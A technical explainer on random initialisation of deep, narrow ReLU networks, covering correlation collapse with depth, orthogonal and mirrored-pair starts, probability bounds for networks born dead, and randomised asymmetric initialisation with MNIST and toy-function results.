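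Kogler and colleagues' method, Lyapunov initialisation, raises the standard deviation of the weights until the Lyapunov exponent is zero. At width 8, the standard deviation rises from about 0.50 to 0.60. The average squared output length then grows by about 46% per layer, or 2 × 10¹⁶-fold over 100 layers, because a few networks produce extremely large outputs. No single variance can keep the exponent at zero and the average squared length constant. Output lengths also still spread further apart with depth, so they propose drawing several sets of starting weights and keeping the one whose average output length is closest to 1.

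On MNIST, with 100 layers of 10 units and 100 random seeds, all variants of the method clearly outperformed Glorot, He and scaled orthogonal starts. Some runs did not train at all and most of the others scored above 85%, so the benefit was a higher chance of training. Selecting among several starts helped in the first five epochs but not later. In another test, networks with 60 layers of width 2 were trained on a polynomial of degree 5. With He initialisation the median error stayed at about 3.2, as if the network always output zero. With a Lyapunov start using orthogonal matrices it fell to 0.35, and to 0.10 with selection. These medians exclude the worst 20 of 100 runs for each method.

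### How different inputs become alike

Widening the layers removes most of the variation in size, but it leaves another problem that does not depend on size. The correlation c between two inputs at a given layer is the cosine of the angle between their lists of outputs, and it is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. In a very wide network with Gaussian weights and no biases, each layer changes c to

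f(c) = c/2 + (c/π) · arcsin(c) + (1/π) · √(1 − c²).

Singh and Sreejith (2021), in *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights*, give this correlation map in their analysis of signals in random ReLU networks. Starting with two inputs at right angles, c rises as follows:

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 | 0.681 | 0.736 | 0.872 |

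At c = 0, a unit's pre-activations for the two inputs are independent Gaussian values. If they are scaled to variance 1, each has an average of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 after the ReLU. The product of the two outputs therefore has an average of 0.399² ≈ 0.159, and dividing by the mean square, 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.318 after one layer. The correlation is positive because ReLU outputs are never negative, so they have a positive average for both inputs even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Even two exactly opposite inputs, with c = −1, have correlation 0 after one layer.

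If c is the cosine of an angle θ, then f(c) − c = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π. This difference is zero at θ = 0 and positive for every larger angle up to π, because its derivative, θ sin θ/π, is positive between 0 and π. So c rises at every layer unless it is already 1, and applying the map repeatedly takes any pair of inputs towards c = 1. At small angles, each layer reduces θ by about θ²/(3π), so θ falls roughly as 3π divided by the number of layers. For the pair in the table, θ is about 5 degrees after 100 layers. The two lists then differ in little except length, and if the two inputs were equally long, the network gives almost the same output for both.

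The formula for f does not contain σ, so changing the weight variance does not keep the correlation from approaching 1. Random biases raise the correlation further, because they add the same number to a unit's pre-activation for both inputs. With random biases and weight variance 1/n, the gap between c and 1 eventually halves at every layer. Singh and Sreejith simulated networks of width 2,048 and found that the correlation approached 1 at every weight variance they tried. The correlation can settle below 1 if each unit's incoming weights are anti-correlated instead of independent.

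In networks of finite width the typical angle falls faster. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, derive the approximation

ln sin²θ′ ≈ ln sin²θ − (2/(3π)) · θ − 2/n

for small angles and a layer of width n. The last term makes the angle shrink exponentially, at least as fast as e raised to minus the sum of reciprocal widths. This sum therefore governs both the variation in size and part of the loss of distinction. The middle term remains in the limit of infinite width, so no width prevents the angle from shrinking.

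The angle also varies between networks. For two inputs that start 0.1 radians apart, the approximation predicts a typical angle of about 0.07 after 30 layers of 256 units, with one standard deviation being a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. In simulations of 5,000 such networks, Jakub and Nica found that a refined version of the formula closely matched the whole distribution of angles.

Differences between inputs seem to disappear more slowly when measured over many inputs at once. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) fed 100 random inputs into networks with 50 layers and widths from 30 to 3,000, and compared the part of the signal common to all inputs with the part that varies. The infinite-width theory overestimated how much the common part dominated, but was more accurate for wider networks. The two results may differ because a variance over 100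 inputs depends most on the inputs that remain far apart, while Jakub and Nica average the logarithm of the angle between two inputs.

Jakub and Nica also trained 45 architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, ten times each for one epoch. Networks with a smaller predicted angle at the start tended to have lower test accuracy. A follow-up paper, *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023), reports that the results of these networks also varied more between runs. Neither finding shows that the angle is the cause, because deep and narrow networks have both small angles and strongly varying signal sizes.

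### Orthogonal weights

Independent Gaussian weights stretch some directions of the signal and shrink others, and these distortions multiply with depth. An orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so it preserves all lengths and angles. This suggests a stricter goal than keeping the average length of the signal constant. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) describes dynamical isometry as error signals travelling back through the network without distortion. This requires all singular values of the Jacobian, the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions, to be close to 1. He initialisation only keeps the mean of their squares at 1.

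One paper reports that deep linear networks with orthogonal starting weights achieve dynamical isometry, and that the number of epochs they need for learning does not grow with depth, whereas it does with Gaussian weights. It also reports that switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights in non-linear networks had given mixed results.

With ReLU, orthogonal weights reduce the random variation in length but do not remove it. The matrix needs a factor of √2 to make up for the half of the signal that the ReLU removes on average, but the amount removed is random, so the length still varies. For a random orthogonal matrix times √2, the pre-activations are spread evenly over a sphere, and the calculation used for Gaussian weights then gives a factor of 1 + 3/(N + 2) per layer instead of 1 + 5/N. In a wide layer, the pre-activations for two inputs are again nearly Gaussian with the same correlation,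 so the correlation map f applies unchanged.

### Mirrored pairs of units

Burkholz and Dubatovka prevent the ReLU from removing anything at the start. They divide each layer into two halves and set its weight matrix to

W = [W₀, −W₀; −W₀, W₀],

where the semicolon separates the upper and lower rows of blocks. Each unit in the first half then has a partner in the second half with opposite incoming weights. If the first unit's pre-activation is z, its partner's is −z. For z = −3, for example, they output 0 and 3. The next layer gives the two units opposite weights, v and −v, and receives v · 0 − v · 3 = −3v, which is v times the original z. The pair has passed on the full signal, including its sign, and one of its two units is active whenever z is not zero.

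At the start, the whole network is therefore linear and applies one W₀ after another. Training can still make it non-linear, because the two units of a pair are active for different examples and receive different updates.

If W₀ is a Gaussian matrix with variance 2/N, wide networks preserve the angles between inputs. The length still varies as in a linear network of width N/2, which gives a factor of 1 + 4/N per layer, hardly better than He initialisation. This is the mirrored start that failed in the deep networks of Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues. If W₀ is orthogonal, the pre-activations preserve every length and angle exactly, at any width and depth, and the network has perfect dynamical isometry. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues did not include this version in their comparison, and it contradicts their hypothesis that all fully random starts with off-diagonal weights suffer from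 vanishing or exploding variance.

| Start with N units per layer | Growth of the second moment per layer | Over 50 layers of width 10 | Correlation of two perpendicular signals after 10 wide layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Gaussian | 1 + 5/N | 6 × 10⁸ | 0.87 |
| Orthogonal times √2 | 1 + 3/(N + 2) | 7 × 10⁴ | 0.87 |
| Mirrored pairs, Gaussian W₀ | 1 + 4/N | 2 × 10⁷ | 0 |
| Mirrored pairs, orthogonal W₀ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

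Burkholz and Dubatovka compared the two mirrored starts with He initialisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained fully connected networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 100, 300 or 500 units for 10,000 steps, with 100 runs per setting on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. Both mirrored starts were consistently more accurate, and the orthogonal one was the most reliable. Accuracy with He initialisation fell with depth. The length varies little at these sizes, since ten layers raise the second moment by a factor of only 1.6 even at width 100. The advantage therefore probably comes from keeping the inputs distinct, or from the linear start itself.

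The tests used no batch normalisation and at most ten hidden layers, so they do not show how the orthogonal version trains at the depths where the other random starts fail. Exact preservation also ends with the first update, because training does not keep W₀ orthogonal or the pairs mirrored. Until the pairs separate, a layer of N units carries only N/2 independent values, so the network effectively starts at half its width.

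## Networks that are dead before training begins

In a narrow ReLU network with random weights, the signal from an input usually shrinks with depth, and it can vanish completely. If every unit in a hidden layer has a negative pre-activation for an input, the layer outputs only zeros, and the layers above receive no information about that input. If one layer outputs only zeros for all the data, the network computes a constant function before training starts. Such a network is born dead, and gradient descent cannot revive it. Choosing a better variance for the weights does not help, because only the signs of the pre-activations matter.

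### Off units, dead units and dead layers

A ReLU unit is off for an input if its pre-activation is zero or negative, and on otherwise. Units are normally off for some inputs and on for others. Unit A in the first example, with incoming weights (1, −1), is off for the input (1, 2) but on for (3, 1). A dead unit is off for every input in the data.

A layer can be off for one input without containing a dead unit. Suppose a layer has two units with weights (1, −1) and (−3, 1), and the data are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 4). For (1, 2) both pre-activations are −1, so the layer is off. For (3, 1) they are 2 and −8, and for (1, 4) they are −3 and 1, so each unit is on for one input. A dead layer is off for every input in the data, so all its units are dead.

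A network with a dead layer is born dead, meaning its output is constant, because the layers above the dead one receive the same zeros whatever the input. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* proves that the converse holds with probability 1 if the weights come from a continuous distribution. Suppose the network gives the same output for all the data. Random weights almost never turn two different lists of activations into the same numbers, so the last hidden layer must produce the same list for every input. If that list is not all zeros, some unit has the same positive pre-activation for every input, so the layer below must also produce the same list for every input. The same reasoning applies to each layer further down, but the inputs themselves differ, so some layer must produce only zeros.

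### Why each unit is off with probability one half

The calculation for a single unit needs only the symmetry of the distribution. Let z = w · h + b be the pre-activation, where h is the list of outputs from the layer below. If the weights and the bias have sign-symmetric distributions, (w, b) and (−w, −b) are equally likely. Swapping them flips the sign of z, so z is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the distribution is continuous, z is also nonzero with probability 1 unless h and b are both zero, so outside that case the unit is off with probability 1/2.

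Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, give a geometric argument. The inputs for which a unit is off fill one side of a plane through the input space (a hyperplane in more than three dimensions). Reversing the signs of the weights and the bias swaps the two sides, and each input lies on exactly one side.

The variance does not matter in this argument, since multiplying the weights by a positive number does not change the sign of z. The shape of the distribution does not matter either, and each weight can have a different distribution. Continuity does matter, because if the weights can only be +1 or −1 and h = (1, 1), then z is zero half the time and the unit is off with probability 3/4.

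The units in a layer have independent random starting weights, so all N of them are off for a given input with probability 2⁻ᴺ. This is 25% at width 2, about 3% at width 5 and about 0.1% at width 10. He and Glorot initialisation give the same probabilities.

### How the probability grows with depth

Take a network of depth L with N units in each of its L − 1 hidden layers and no biases. A non-zero input passes the first hidden layer, in the sense that at least one unit is on, with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. If it does, the next layer receives a list that is not all zeros, so the same argument applies again. The input passes every hidden layer with probability (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)^(L−1). In a born-dead network no input passes, including this one, and so

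P(born dead) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)^(L−1).

If the layers have different widths, the power becomes a product with one factor per hidden layer. Without biases, the right-hand side is the exact probability that the network outputs zero for one given input. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) derives this probability. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) obtains the same product as the probability mass at zero in the output distribution of random networks.

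For a network of depth 10, which has nine hidden layers, the bound on the risk of being dead before training is 1 − 0.75⁹ = 92.5% at width 2. It falls to 70% at width 3, 25% at width 5 and 0.9% at width 10. Once the bound is small, adding one unit to every hidden layer roughly halves it.

### How close the bound is

The bound comes from a single input, and a network with many inputs is born dead only if all of them are off. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, therefore also prove a lower bound for networks without biases whose input is a single number x. In such a network, multiplying x by a positive number multiplies all the hidden outputs by the same number. Every positive input therefore meets the same fate, and so does every negative one. Each layer carries only two lists, one for x = 1 and one for x = −1, and the network is in one of three states:

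- **Dead.** Both lists are zero.
- **Single.** One list is zero, or each list is a multiple of the other. The two signs of x then behave like one input, and the next layer is dead with probability 2⁻ᴺ.
- **Separate.** The two lists are non-zero and point in different directions. The next layer is dead with probability at least 4⁻ᴺ.

A network can move up this list from layer to layer but never down. The figure 4⁻ᴺ requires that a unit is on for the first input vector and off for the second with probability at most 1/4. Gaussian weights satisfy this because two vectors without negative entries are at most 90 degrees apart.

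At width 2, the two weights of the first layer have the same sign in half of all networks. Both neurons are then off for every input on one side of zero, which puts the network in the single state. The other half start in the separate state. For a network in the separate state, the lower bound uses a probability of 1/16 for death at the next layer, 1/2 for a move to the single state and 7/16 for no change. Networks in the single state die with probability 1/4 per layer. In a network of depth 10, which has eight more hidden layers after the first, the bound gives an 87% probability of death.

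Lu and colleagues also estimated the probability by simulating a million random networks for each combination of width and depth. The table compares their estimates with the two bounds.

| Depth | Width | Lower bound, one input number | Figure given by Lu and colleagues | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 87% | About 88% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 51% | About 60% | 70% |
| 10 | 5 | 6% | More than 10% | 25% |
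| 10 | 10 | 0.008% | Less than 1% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 4 | 52% | About 63% | 71% |

At width 2 the bounds are nearly equal, because most networks soon reach the single state. In wider networks the two lists stay separate for longer, so a layer must switch off two different signals at once, and the lower bound is far below the upper one.

### Bounds for inputs of any kind

Rister and Rubin prove a lower bound on the risk that holds for any set of inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a layer above the first is certainly dead if none of its weights or biases is positive. A layer with N units and N inputs has N² weights and N biases, and each is negative with probability 1/2. Their formula counts the k layers that have a ReLU, and the networks here have no ReLU on the output layer, so k = L − 1. With that conversion, the probability that the network is alive satisfies

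(1 − 2⁻ᴺ)^(L−1) ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−N²−N))^(L−2).

If all biases start at zero, the exponent −N² − N becomes −N², and the left-hand side is again the single-input bound. For these networks at depth 10, the right-hand side implies that at least 40% are born dead at width 2 and at least 1.6% at width 3, so this bound quickly loses its practical value as the width grows.

At any fixed width, each additional layer has the same positive probability of being dead regardless of its input, so the probability that the network is born dead tends to 1 as the depth grows. Lu and colleagues prove this without assuming symmetry, requiring only that each unit's weights and bias are all negative with a probability above some fixed positive number. At a fixed depth, the born-dead probability tends to 0 as the width grows.

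Rister and Rubin's right-hand bound is exact for a single hidden layer that receives every possible input. Any unit with non-zero weights is on for half of the input space, so the layer is never dead, and both the bound and the true probability are 1. The left-hand bound is exact at any depth when the data consist of a single non-zero point.

The single-input figure is also a good approximation for deep networks with many inputs, partly because the probability that at least one of M inputs passes every layer is at most M times the probability for a given one. For 1,000 inputs, width 2 and depth 42, this bound is 1,000 · 0.75⁴¹, or about 0.8%, so more than 99% of such networks are born dead, however varied the data.

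The other reason is that the angle between signals shrinks with depth, as described in the previous section. The probability that a random unit without a bias is on for one of two signals and off for the other is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. At 5 degrees, this is less than 3%. A deep layer therefore tends to be on for all inputs or off for all inputs.

Rister and Rubin tested this with 1,024 random networks at each setting, with widths from 1 to 15 and up to 256 ReLU layers. The data were 1,024 Gaussian points whose dimension equalled the network's width. The share of living networks always lay between the two bounds and quickly approached the single-input bound as depth increased. Their general proof of this convergence, for networks that grow in both width and depth, assumes that the outputs vary less and less across the data relative to their average. The simulations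 did not show the rapid decline in relative variation that they expected from this assumption, but the share still converged, so the assumption may be stronger than necessary.

### How wide a network must be

The upper bound gives a simple rule for choosing the width. Since 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)^(L−1) is at most (L − 1) · 2⁻ᴺ, which is less than L · 2⁻ᴺ, the born-dead probability stays below δ if

N = log₂(L/δ).

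For 50 layers and a risk of 1%, this gives log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3, so 13 units per layer are enough. The introduction to Lu and colleagues' paper swaps the letters for width and depth, giving the rule as L = Ω(log₂(N/δ)). That would require a minimum depth for each width, but more depth makes a dead network more likely. The corollary they prove later in the paper has the letters in the right places.

Rister and Rubin solve the single-input formula exactly. For a probability p that a given input passes every layer, the width is N = −log₂(1 − p^(1/(L−1))). For 50 layers and p = 0.99 this is 12.25, which again rounds up to 13. The two formulas also agree, after rounding up, for all the cases in this table:

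| Depth | Width for a risk of at most 10% | Width for a risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 50 | 9 | 13 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 17 |

These widths are conservative, because the true probability is lower than the bound when the data contain different inputs. Adding one unit per layer doubles the depth the rule allows.

The safe-width diagram in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* uses the same formula, but for networks that also apply a ReLU to the output layer, so a network of depth L has L layers that can be dead instead of L − 1. The difference matters little except at small depths.

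The same reasoning covers convolutional layers, with the number of kernels replacing the number of units. If a kernel's outputs are off at every position in an image, reversing the signs of its weights and bias turns them on, except any that are exactly zero. So a kernel is off for a whole image with probability at most 1/2, and Rister and Rubin's left-hand bound still holds.

A network wide enough to avoid death may still train poorly. To avoid death, the width only needs to grow with the logarithm of the depth, but keeping the signal size steady takes much more width. The 50-layer network with 13 units per layer is very probably alive, but the log-normal approximation from the previous section puts the typical mean square of its signal at about 10⁻⁴ of the starting value.

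Networks in common use are far wider than the rule requires. For 1,000 layers of 64 units, the bound on the probability of a dead start is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The problem affects deep networks with only a few units per layer, which Lu and colleagues study because they appear in theories of function approximation and in methods for solving differential equations. One theorem they cite guarantees that sufficiently deep ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function if their width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. For a function with one input and one output, that width is 2. A randomly initialized network of width 2 is almost always dead at the depths the theorem may require.

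### What random biases change

Most ReLU networks start with all biases at zero. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for some input, then every later pre-activation for that input is also exactly zero. This can happen at different layers for different inputs, and the network is born dead if it happens for every input.

If biases are drawn at random from a sign-symmetric distribution, a layer that receives only zeros has pre-activations equal to its biases. Each unit is still on with probability 1/2, so the layers above a switched-off layer usually produce non-zero outputs. These outputs depend only on the weights and biases, not on the network's input.

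*Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* shows that, for a given input, the output equals the bias of the output layer with probability 2⁻ᴺ, where N is the width of the last hidden layer. At width 2 this is 25% at any depth. The born-dead probability differs from this figure because a dead layer anywhere in the network makes the output constant, even if the layers above it are active. The probability that at least one hidden layer is off for the given input is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)^(L−1), which Lu and colleagues prove is an upper bound on the born-dead probability.

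Random biases weaken the lower bounds. A layer must have N² + N parameters with the right sign to be dead whatever it receives, so at depth 10 and width 2, Rister and Rubin's lower bound on the share of born-dead networks falls from 40% to 12%. Lu and colleagues' lower bound for networks that take a single number as input does not apply, since it assumes zero biases. For a network to be born dead, all inputs must also be off in the same layer. If one input is off only at layer 3 and another only at layer 5, the network can still tell them apart.

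### Why gradient descent cannot revive the network

In a born-dead network, the lowest dead layer blocks every gradient that could revive it. Call this layer ℓ. Backpropagation then gives the following results for every example in the data:

1. All units in layer ℓ have slope 0, so their error signals are zero, and their weights and biases have zero gradient.
2. The error signals in the layers below are weighted sums of those zeros, so these layers have zero gradients as well.
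3. The weights that lead from layer ℓ to the next layer also have zero gradient, because each gradient contains the output of a unit in layer ℓ as a factor.

Layers 1 to ℓ therefore never change, layer ℓ stays dead, and at every step the network gives the same output for all inputs. If the biases started at zero, the hidden layers above ℓ have pre-activations of zero, where the ReLU's slope is 0 by convention, so only the output layer's biases can change. If the biases were random, the weights and biases above ℓ may change too, but they can only alter the value of that shared output.

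Momentum and Adam do not help, because their running averages start at zero and a zero gradient keeps them there. Methods that use curvature also fail, because derivatives of every order with respect to the weights and biases up to layer ℓ are zero. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* trained networks of depth 10 and width 2 on |x|, which two ReLU units can represent exactly as φ(x) + φ(−x). About 90% of the networks ended as constant functions with each of the eight optimisers it tried, which included plain gradient descent, Adam and two methods that estimate curvature (BFGS and L-BFGS). The proportion was about the same whether the starting weights had He's variance, Glorot's or the older 1/n.

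Training moves the constant c to the value with the lowest loss. Under squared loss, the derivative of the mean of (c − y)² over the targets y is 2(c − ȳ), where ȳ is the mean of the targets, so c ends at the mean. Under absolute loss, the derivative of the mean of |c − y| is the share of targets below c minus the share above it, so c ends at the median. For the targets 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8, the network would end at 2 under squared loss and at 1 under absolute loss. The paper's trained networks also ended at the mean under squared loss and the median under absolute loss.

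A collapsed network can have a moderate loss, which makes the failure easy to miss. In *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025), one trained network of depth 8 had collapsed to a constant function and another of the same depth had not. The collapsed network had the lower mean squared error, although its largest error was greater.

### Networks that are stuck but not constant

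A network can also be stuck if it is dead on only part of the data. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* proves that under squared loss all gradients are zero if the network fits the target exactly on some inputs and, on each connected region of the remaining inputs, outputs a constant equal to the mean target in that region.

A network that is alive can still be stuck under gradient descent on the whole distribution of inputs. One example is the network φ(x − c) + c, with c = √6 − √3 ≈ 0.717, trained to fit |x| on inputs spread evenly between −√3 and √3. Above c, the output is x, which is correct. Below c, the hidden unit is off and the output is c, which is exactly the mean of |x| between −√3 and c. The output bias gets no gradient because the errors below c average to zero, and the hidden unit gets none because it is only on where the error is zero. The experiments on |x| produced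 such half-fitted functions in a small share of runs.

### Methods that are not plain gradient descent

The theorem that no gradient method can revive a born-dead network assumes that a zero gradient leaves the parameters unchanged. Weight decay violates this assumption, but a network with zero biases stays dead, because shrinking the weights does not change the sign of any pre-activation.

With non-zero biases, decay can in principle revive a unit. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer has incoming weight −1 and bias 0.5, and receives the value 1 from a unit below. Its pre-activation is −0.5, so the unit is off. If decay shrinks all weights and biases in both layers to 40% of their values, the incoming value becomes 0.4, the weight −0.4 and the bias 0.2. The pre-activation is then −0.16 + 0.2 = 0.04, and the unit is on.

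Another way around the theorem is to change the backward pass. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) keeps the ReLU in the forward pass but replaces its slope in backpropagation with that of a smooth function. The replacement slope is nonzero for most negative pre-activations, so error signals can pass through dead layers and change their weights. The paper repeated the |x| experiment with ten hidden layers of width 2. Over 100 runs, 15% of the networks collapsed, compared with 93.6% in Lu and colleagues' 1,000 runs with He initialisation and the ordinary slope. If the new runs also started from sign-symmetric weights, roughly three quarters of them must have started dead and recovered. The comparison is inexact because the two sets of runs used different training schedules. On three other target functions, between 2% and 9% of the networks collapsed.

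Adding independent random noise to each weight during training can also move a network out of the dead state. Ordinary minibatch noise does not have this effect, because every example has a zero gradient in the blocked layers of a born-dead network. However, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, show that independent weight noise can make matters worse over a long time. They study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with independent Gaussian noise on every weight, and include a penalty on large weights with strength λ. For losses that grow without limit when any non-zero function is scaled up, they prove that the long-run probability of a network that outputs zero everywhere tends to 1 as λ goes to zero.

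In a ReLU network without biases and with at least two hidden layers, the dead networks fill a region of weight space with positive volume, since a layer whose weights are all negative stays dead if its weights change slightly. Multiplying all the weights of a dead network by 10 leaves it dead, with the same loss. Multiplying all the weights of a live network of depth L by 10 multiplies its output by 10ᴸ, which usually makes the loss enormous. As the noise moves the weights away from zero and nothing pulls them back, dead networks make up a growing share of the space with a tolerable loss.

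Portilheiro and colleagues observed this outcome, which they call neural heat death, in simulations. They ran 512 copies of a ReLU network with three hidden layers on the inputs 1 and −1. Without the penalty, the share of networks that output zero rose steadily towards 1, and the loss rose with it. With the penalty, the share settled at the level the theory predicts for each λ. These results apply to training with constant noise on every weight and no time limit, so they do not predict how often ordinary training kills a network.

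## Randomised asymmetric initialisation

With sign-symmetric weights, a unit is off for any given input with probability 1/2, and every bound on born-dead networks in the previous section follows from that. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed breaking the symmetry with randomised asymmetric initialisation (RAI), which gives each unit one positive weight or bias and draws the rest from a narrow Gaussian centred on zero. For a network of depth 10 and width 2 with one input, RAI cuts the probability of being born dead from about 88% to about 22%.

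### The algorithm

A unit with N inputs has N + 1 numbers to initialise, because its bias acts like the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. RAI sets them as follows:

1. In the first layer, use He initialisation, with all biases at zero.
2. In every later layer, pick one of each unit's N + 1 numbers at random, all with equal probability.
3. Draw that number from the Beta(2,1) distribution, which has density 2x between 0 and 1.
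4. Draw the other N numbers from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ_w/√N, where σ_w ≈ 0.6007.

The positive number has a mean of 2/3, so it is usually much larger than the Gaussian values. With ten inputs, those have a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.45 under He initialisation. The random choice is made separately for each unit, so no two units start identical.

### Why one positive weight helps

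Suppose the positive value X is assigned to the weight on an input with value h, or to the bias, in which case h = 1. The pre-activation is z = hX + Y, where Y is the sum of all the Gaussian terms. Y is as likely to be positive as negative, and hX is never negative because ReLU outputs are never negative. The unit is therefore off with probability at most 1/2, and less than 1/2 when h > 0.

Take a layer of width 2 that receives the outputs 1 and 1 from the layer below. With the bias, three ones enter each unit, so it does not matter which of them gets the positive weight. Each Gaussian value has standard deviation 0.6007/√2 ≈ 0.425, and Y, the sum of two of them, has standard deviation 0.6007. The unit is off when Y is below −X, which has probability

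P(off) = ∫₀¹ 2x · Φ(−x/0.6007) dx ≈ 0.151,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Both units are off with probability 0.151² ≈ 0.023. Under He initialisation the figures are 0.5 and 0.25.

The gain is smaller if some units in the layer below are off, because a positive weight on a zero input has no effect. If the units below output 1 and 0, a unit is off with probability 0.22 and the whole layer with probability 0.05. Singh and Sreejith calculated numerically that a unit under RAI is off with probability 0.36 when the network's input is standard Gaussian noise. A layer of ten such units is still about 27 times less likely to be off than if each unit were off with probability 0.5.

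The argument fails if inputs can be negative, which is why the first layer keeps He initialisation. If a layer with two units received −1 and −1, a positive weight would lower the pre-activation in two of the three picks. Each unit would then be off with probability 0.62 and the whole layer with probability 0.38, both higher than under He initialisation.

### Where 0.6007 comes from

Positive weights raise the signal's average size, so the Gaussian weights must be smaller than in He initialisation to keep the signal from exploding. Lu and colleagues choose σ_w by bounding the mean square of a unit's output. Let every layer have N units, and let s be 1 plus the sum of the squared outputs of the layer below, where the 1 accounts for the bias.

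1. If the positive value falls on input h, the Gaussian part Y has variance (σ_w²/N)(s − h²).
2. Half the time Y is positive, and the squared output is Y² + 2hX|Y| + h²X². The other half of the time Y is negative, and the squared output is at most h²X².
3. The Beta(2,1) distribution has mean 2/3 and mean square 1/2, and the mean of |Y| is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Inserting these values gives an upper bound on the mean squared output for each choice of h.
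4. Averaging over the N + 1 possible picks, and bounding the middle term with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives at most C · s/(N + 1), where

C = σ_w²/2 + (2/3)√(2/π) · σ_w + 1/2.

If S is the expected sum of squared outputs in one layer, the next layer's sum S′ therefore satisfies

S′ ≤ C · (N/(N + 1)) · (1 + S).

Setting C = 1 gives a quadratic equation whose positive solution is σ_w ≈ 0.6007. With this value S cannot settle above N, so the mean square of a unit's output stays at or below about 1 in very deep layers. The mean square cannot fall to zero, because the biases add a fixed amount at every layer.

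The choice of Beta(2,1) is a convention. The theorem allows any distribution on a bounded positive range whose mean is at least half the maximum. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 would also work, with σ_w ≈ 0.82.

The bound is conservative. In simulations of networks with 2,048 units per layer, Singh and Sreejith found that the signal's length stayed finite for σ_w² up to 0.72, twice the 0.36 that RAI uses. The condition also controls only an average, and Kogler and colleagues show for other random initialisations that preserving an average does not make the signal stable in deep, narrow networks.

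### Results on small target functions

Lu and colleagues tested RAI against He initialisation on four target functions, with 1,000 training runs for each function and method. Each network's width was the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. Each run used the Adam optimizer with default settings and 3,000 training points spread uniformly between −√3 and √3 in each input.

For |x|, with depth 10 and width 2, every run ended in one of three ways:

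| Result for \|x\| | He initialisation | RAI |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed to a constant | 93.6% | 40.3% |
| Fitted on one side and constant on the other | 4.2% | 22.4% |
| Fitted exactly | 2.2% | 37.3% |

The second target was x · sin(5x), and the third was a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, plus a small sine wave. The fourth had two inputs and two outputs, |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂|, and the networks trained on it had depth 20 and width 4. For these three targets, Lu and colleagues recorded only whether a run collapsed, because the other outcomes were hard to classify. Many of the runs that did not collapse fitted only part of the target.

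A collapsed run may have been dead from the start or may have died in training. To separate the two cases, Lu and colleagues subtracted the share of networks born dead, estimated by simulation, from the share of runs that collapsed. The last column below gives the share that died in training divided by the share that started alive.

| Target | Start | Collapsed in total | Born dead | Died in training | Share of living networks that died in training |
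|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | He | 93.6% | 88% | 5.6% | 47% |
| | RAI | 40.3% | 22% | 18.3% | 23% |
| x · sin(5x) | He | 91.9% | 88% | 3.9% | 33% |
| | RAI | 29.2% | 22% | 7.2% | 9% |
| Jump plus sine | He | 93.8% | 88% | 5.8% | 48% |
| | RAI | 32.6% | 22% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Two inputs, two outputs | He | 76.8% | 63% | 13.8% | 37% |
| | RAI | 9.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 6% |

On the three targets with one input, more RAI networks than He networks died in training, but only because far more RAI networks were alive at the start. Among networks that started alive, RAI had the lower death rate on every target.

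The figures for the two-input target are less certain, because the born-dead shares come from simulations of single-input networks. A network with two inputs is born dead only if its output is constant in every direction, so under He initialisation the true share is at most 63%. More of the collapses may therefore have happened during training.

RAI changes only how a network is initialised, so it cannot revive a unit that dies during training. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* makes this point when arguing for its modified backward pass. Networks trained with that method fitted |x| in 77% of 100 runs. The 37.3% figure for RAI comes from Lu and colleagues' runs, which used a different training schedule.

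### Redrawing the weights until the network is alive

A simpler remedy would be to keep He initialisation and redraw the weights whenever the network is born dead, which one pass of the data through the network is enough to check. At depth 10 and width 2, about 12% of He networks are alive, so this would take about eight draws on average.

The experiment on |x| suggests that redrawing dead He networks until they start alive would not match RAI. With He initialisation, 12% of networks started alive and 2.2% ended with an exact fit, so about 18% of the live networks succeeded. With RAI, 78% started alive and 37.3% ended with an exact fit, a success rate of about 48% among live networks. The He rate rests on only 22 successful runs and is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, but the gap is much larger than that. Lu and colleagues did not run the redrawing experiment.

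The likely reason is that a living He network has often lost half of the data. As the previous section explained, the first hidden layer outputs zero for every x on one side of zero in half of all He networks of width 2. In three-eighths of the rest, the second hidden layer does this for one side but not both. Most of the networks that survive to depth 10 therefore have a constant output on one side of zero, though not overall.

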